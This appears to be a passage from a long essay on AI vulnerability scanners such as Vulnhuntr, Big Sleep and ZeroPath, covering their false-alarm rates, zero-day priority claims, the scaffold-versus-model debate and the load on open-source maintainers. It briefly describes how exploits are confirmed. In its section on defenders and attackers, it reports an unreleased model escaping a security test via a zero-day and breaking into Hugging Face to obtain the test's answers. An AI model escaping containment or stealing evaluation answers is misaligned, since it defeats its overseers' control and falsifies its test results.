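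### What an alarm is worth

The main test used 80 flawed program versions and 80 repaired ones. Vulnhuntr's recall of 0.45 means that it correctly flagged 36 of the flawed versions. Its precision of 0.52 means that it raised about 69 alarms in total, about 33 of them false. The tool therefore hardly distinguished between the two groups, flagging 45% of the flawed versions and 41% of the repaired ones.

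Precision also depends on how common flaws are. Suppose that only 5% of programs have a flaw of the kind being sought, and that someone runs Vulnhuntr on 1,000 of them:

- Of the 50 flawed programs, it flags 45%, or about 22.
- Of the 950 sound programs, it flags 41%, or about 392.
- Of the roughly 414 alarms, about 1 in 18 is real.

Choosing programs at random would find a flawed one 1 time in 20, so the alarm adds almost no information.

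This is an illustration, not an estimate of how Vulnhuntr performs in practice. The 5% is an assumption, and Claude might produce far fewer false alarms than Qwen3. A repaired program is also unusually easy to mistake for a flawed one, because most of its code is the same. But a real user would have to deal with the unrelated alarms that Wang and colleagues ignored.

PySEType's own results show a similar drop. Its precision was 87% when half the programs were flawed. On the 103 popular projects, it reported 33 findings, of which 15 were serious flaws and two were minor, so its precision was about 52% even counting the minor ones. Wang and colleagues attribute the decline to larger and more complex programs, but a lower share of flawed code would also reduce precision.

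Running the program can remove most of the false alarms because the result doesn't depend on the model's reading of the code. Suppose, again for illustration, that a test confirms 80% of the real findings and wrongly confirms 1% of the false ones. About 18 real findings and 4 false ones would remain of the 414 alarms. If a maintainer received only those reports, about four in five would be right.

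For local file inclusion, a tester can put a file containing a random string outside the permitted folder and see whether the server returns the string. For remote code execution, the tester can send code that tells the server to pause for a set time and see whether the response is delayed by that much. Testing for insecure direct object references takes more judgement, because the tester has to know which users are supposed to see a record.

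Someone also has to install the target on an isolated machine, often with a database and several user accounts, which can take much longer than the scan. If the model's proof of concept fails, the flaw may still be real, since the attack may only need a small correction.

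## What Vulnhuntr shows about AI and hacking

### Who found the first zero-day with AI

Protect AI put "World's first autonomous AI-discovered 0day vulnerabilities" at the top of Vulnhuntr's README. Within days of the release, a competitor published findings with earlier dates. In *Autonomous Discovery of Critical Zero-Days*, Karger (2024) listed 19 flaws that the AI scanner from his company, ZeroPath, had found in open-source projects. The earliest, dated July 21, 2024, is a local file inclusion in the voice server Fonoster, and a remote code execution flaw in Uptrain is dated a day later. Vulnhuntr looks for both types of flaw. Eight more flaws, dated September 2, are in RAGFlow and let one user read, move or delete another's data.

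If these dates are right, Protect AI's finds would have to be older for it to have been first, and the README doesn't date them. But ZeroPath reported its dates itself, and only three of the 19 entries had a CVE number when Karger published the list. Karger didn't claim to be first. He traced the field back to 2023 and to researchers in AIxCC, a contest that the US defence research agency DARPA set up for AI systems that find and repair flaws. He also conceded that most of his company's finds were simple and that a security researcher reviewing the code could have caught them.

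Google made a narrower claim about Big Sleep, an AI agent from its security team Project Zero and its AI laboratory DeepMind. Big Sleep found a flaw in SQLite, a very widely used database program. Google Project Zero (2024) called this the first public example of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory-safety flaw in widely used software. A memory-safety flaw lets a program read or write memory outside the space set aside for the data. Python code rarely has such flaws, and they are not among the seven classes of flaw Vulnhuntr looks for, so both companies could be right. According to ITPro's *Google's Big Sleep AI model just found a zero-day vulnerability*, Google acknowledged that AI tools had already found other kinds of flaw. Google also credited Team Atlanta, an AIxCC entrant, with finding a less serious flaw in SQLite earlier.

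Protect AI published its zero-days only a week or two before Google published the SQLite flaw that Big Sleep found. McInerney told Help Net Security that Protect AI had disclosed them "well before tools like Google's Big Sleep", but the known dates don't support "well before". Google reported the SQLite flaw to the developers in early October 2024, and they fixed it the same day. huntr reserved the CVE number for Vulnhuntr's RAGFlow finding on October 18.

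The word "autonomous" also overstates the independence of both tools. Google's researchers chose SQLite, collected recent changes to its code, removed the trivial ones by hand, and asked the agent to look for similar mistakes that the developers had not fixed. The agent then worked alone. Its first test input failed because it required a missing module, so the agent wrote another, ran it and crashed the program. Vulnhuntr can choose its own starting files, although McInerney usually chose them himself. A person has to test its reports, and until then they have a weaker claim to be called discoveries than a crash that anyone can reproduce.

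### Scaffold or model

McInerney and Salvati built Vulnhuntr on the assumption that a model needs help choosing which code to read. Protect AI thought this would hold even with an unlimited context window, though it accepted that larger windows would make code parsing less necessary, as Cyber Security News reported. Aitel agreed about selecting code but doubted the value of the elaborate prompts, because in his experience their wording mattered less with better models.

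Heelan's results on the Linux kernel are mixed evidence for the importance of the model, though they are often cited for it because he used o3 without a scaffold. He had found a flaw by hand in ksmbd, the kernel's file-sharing server, and tested whether a model could find it too. He gave o3 about 3,300 lines of code, covering the handler for one command and the functions it calls, down to three levels. He asked only for use-after-free flaws, in which a program keeps using memory after releasing it. o3 found the flaw in 8 of 100 runs and made 28 false reports. On the same code, Claude Sonnet 3.7 found it in 3 runs and Claude Sonnet 3.5, a model from 2024, found it in none.

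Heelan then gave o3 the code for all the commands, about 12,000 lines. It found the known flaw once in 100 runs, and one of the other reports described the zero-day. A better model had raised the number of hits from 0 to 8 on the same code, but giving that model nearly four times as much code cut its hits to 1. Heelan had also done by hand much of what Vulnhuntr's scaffold does, following the calls to select the code and limiting the search to one class of flaw. He estimated the ratio of real findings to noise at about 1 to 50.

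By 2026 some researchers thought even this much preparation would soon be unnecessary. In *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, the security researcher Ptacek (2026) predicted that within months much of the important work, "maybe even most of it", would consist of giving an agent a program's source code and typing "find me zero days". The programmer Willison (2026) quotes Ptacek's reasons in *ai-security-research*, a running collection of posts. Ptacek argues that models have already absorbed the documented classes of bug and a vast amount of source code, that agents never get bored, and that they can check their own progress because an exploit either works or doesn't.

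The agent in Ptacek's prediction also has a scaffold, but a general one. A coding agent can search files, run programs and read the results, whereas Vulnhuntr's model can only request a function or class by name. The disagreement is therefore about whether security work needs its own scaffold. Cloudflare, which built one, argues that a generic agent pursues one hypothesis at a time, fills its context window after reading a small part of a real project, and then loses information when it condenses what it has read. The scanner company Checkmarx also found that results tend to get worse as the amount of code grows. Both companies have products to sell, but McInerney made the same complaint in 2024. In *Needle in the haystack*, the bug hunter Devansh takes a middle position, recommending as little permanent scaffolding as possible, along with targeted exploration and verification.

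Niels Provos, a veteran security engineer, has the best evidence that the scaffold matters. In APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026), he describes a system in which a coordinating model decides what to investigate next by reading a journal of earlier steps, never the source code. Other model calls, each starting with an empty context window, examine the code and write programs to test for suspected flaws. With Claude Opus 4.6, the system found a new flaw in a widely used media framework. When Provos kept the same scaffold but replaced Claude with GLM 5.1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI, the system found an 18-year-old flaw in another widely used library.

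Protect AI could not get open models to format their answers correctly in 2024, so a good part of this progress came from better models. Provos accepts that model quality still matters, and a smaller Qwen model he tried couldn't run his system. Using more tokens may also explain some of the success. One of his investigations uses about 10 million tokens with Claude and costs $30 to $150, while an average Vulnhuntr run in the Waterloo test used at most about 54,000 tokens.

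*RealVuln* (Pellew and Raza, 2026), a benchmark of security scanners, shows how much a scanner's results can depend on its particular scaffold. Pellew and Raza ran 15 scanners, not including Vulnhuntr, on 26 deliberately vulnerable Python projects with 676 labelled flaws and 120 harmless pieces of code that look like flaws. Two scanners were specialised AI tools, and ten were general models working as agents with the same short prompt. F3 in the table is a variant of F1 that gives recall nine times the weight of precision. Both scores run from 0 to 100 here.

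| Scanner | Type | Precision | Recall | F1 | F3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolega.Dev | Specialised AI | 0.39 | 0.81 | 52.4 | 73.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | General model | 0.79 | 0.50 | 60.9 | 51.7 |
| Semgrep | Hand-written rules | 0.21 | 0.18 | 18.9 | 17.7 |
| SecLab Taskflow Agent | Specialised AI | 0.61 | 0.08 | 13.7 | 8.4 |

Pellew and Raza conclude that specialised tools form the top tier, but in their own table one specialised tool came first and the other second to last. They also make the tool that came first, Kolega.Dev. They disclose this and have published their data, but they chose F3 as the main measure, and on F1 their product drops to sixth, behind five general models. Users who have to check every alarm by hand, as Vulnhuntr's do, have good reason to prefer F1.

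GitHub's SecLab agent ran on GPT-5.4, a strong model, but found little because its scaffold picks three to five kinds of threat per project and ignores the rest. Vulnhuntr could miss vulnerabilities in the same way, since it checks only a fixed list of seven classes. The benchmark can't show whether selecting code along the call chain still helps, because its 26 projects total only about 20,000 lines and a model can read any one of them in full.

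Palo Alto Networks, which now owns Protect AI, still builds scaffolds. *The Frontier AI Vulnerability Burst*, from its research team Unit 42, describes one called NOVA, which uses several leading models to find, validate and report flaws. Validation is the important addition, because Vulnhuntr reads code without running it. Provos's rule is to form a hypothesis by reading the code and then run something to test it, and he treats anything else as noise. McInerney and Salvati were right that the choice of code matters, and Heelan's results suggest it still did in 2025. Their way of choosing it, with Jedi and seven rounds, is much more dated, because an agent that can search a project and run it doesn't need either.

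### Defenders and attackers

Protect AI released Vulnhuntr to everyone and offered rewards through huntr for vulnerabilities found with it. The argument for releasing it is that the flaws exist whether or not anyone looks for them, and small projects with no security budget can now look. Developers can also scan their code before releasing it. Google's researchers stress this advantage in the SQLite case, where the developers fixed the flaw before it reached an official release, so attackers could not use it. Provos argues that security people had the same debate about earlier tools such as Metasploit, which packages ready-made exploits, and each time decided to let defenders have them.

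Vulnhuntr works equally well for people who don't intend to report what they find. Open-source code is public, the program is free, and bounties attract only those who would rather be paid than break in. False alarms are also less of a problem for attackers, who can test the proofs of concept on a private copy and discard the ones that fail, while maintainers have to consider every report. Vulnhuntr does favour owners of private web applications, because it needs the source code, which outsiders usually don't have.

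PentesterLab (2026), a company that teaches security testing, thinks that people who see mainly a gain for attackers are overlooking the gain for defenders. There is now evidence of both. In May 2026 Google reported that criminals had used a language model to develop an exploit for an unknown flaw. According to the security company AppSecure, the target was widely used open-source software for administering systems, and Google blocked the attack before anyone could carry it out. Google Cloud described how, in 2025, Google used Big Sleep and its own intelligence about attackers to identify a SQLite flaw that only attackers knew about and were about to use. The criminal case shows that the worry about public code is justified. But in both cases a large company with its own intelligence service stopped the attack, and most of the projects on Vulnhuntr's list have nothing comparable.

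Models can now also do much more than Vulnhuntr uses them for. Willison recounts that in July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model, whose safeguards OpenAI had switched off, escaped from a security test by exploiting a zero-day, then broke into Hugging Face to get the test's answers. He also quotes a test in which Anthropic's researchers gave several models 100 tasks that involved exploiting compiled programs. GLM-5.3, a later version of the model Provos used, took full control of the program in 4% of trials, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model especially good at finding flaws, did so in 6%. Earlier models such as Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded. These results weaken the argument against publishing something like Vulnhuntr, because a scaffold that follows function calls and drafts an untested proof of concept adds very little to what an attacker with such a model can already do.

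Zero-days may also matter less than this debate suggests. *Vulnerability Research Isn't Cooked; It's Burned Beyond Recognition* (Jericho, 2026) replied to Ptacek that most hacking doesn't need expensive zero-days. Testers whom companies hire to attack their networks still mostly get in with old, familiar methods. If that's right, a tool like Vulnhuntr affects only part of the problem for attackers and defenders.

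### The work that falls on maintainers

Vulnhuntr makes it easy to produce a convincing report, which somebody else then has to read. In 2025 the security team of Django, one of the frameworks Vulnhuntr looks for, complained of AI-written reports with "inaccurate, misleading, or fictitious content". Its rules now require reporters to say which AI tools they used and to verify that the flaw is real and reproducible. Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of the file-transfer program curl, began banning anyone who submitted what he considered AI slop, and said he would charge them for the wasted time if he could. Submitting Vulnhuntr's report on RAGFlow without testing it would break Django's rules, and huntr's own guide has a similar warning against untested reports.

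Stenberg thought the tools could be useful. In January 2024, before Vulnhuntr existed, he suspected that even a little human checking would make their output much better. In October 2025 he praised a long list of possible bugs that the researcher Joshua Rogers had found in curl with several AI scanners. Stenberg had already made 22 fixes based on the list.

By spring 2026, maintainers were complaining less about bad reports and more about the number of good ones. Willy Tarreau, who helps handle security reports for the Linux kernel, wrote in a post Willison collected that his list had received two or three reports a week two years earlier. It was now receiving five to ten a day, most of them correct, and the team had brought in more maintainers to cope. Stenberg also saw less slop and many good reports, and was spending hours a day on them. Willison later quoted Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains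 the file-copying program rclone. Craig-Wood had received about 20 security reports in the project's first ten years and more than 40 in one month of 2026, and about 75% of them contained something worth looking at. The yearly release of PostgreSQL, a major database, came two months late, mainly because of AI-reported flaws.

Since Protect AI released Vulnhuntr, the bottleneck has shifted from finding flaws accurately to fixing them. When Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, it said that over 99% of the flaws it had found were still unpatched, so it withheld the details. CVE numbers also take longer to get. Craig-Wood used to wait two or three days for GitHub to assign one, but by August 2026 he was waiting three to four weeks. A bounty for Vulnhuntr's findings pays the person who reports a flaw but doesn't help the maintainer fix it unless the reporter also sends a patch.

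Slow repair is more dangerous than it used to be. Huntr gave maintainers weeks of notice before publishing an earlier batch of reports, a practice that relies on few other people finding the same flaw in the meantime. Every day, Tarreau now sees different people report the same bug, and attackers can presumably find such bugs too. Anil Madhavapeddy, who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, saw probes for a file-path flaw like the one in the `get_file` example about ten minutes after a patch became public for discussion. The language PHP had a worse case in October. Researchers had found a serious flaw with the help of AI and reported it on August 24, and the fix was due on October 22. News of the flaw leaked on October 20. PHP's developers moved the release up to October 21, but exploits were already circulating the night before.
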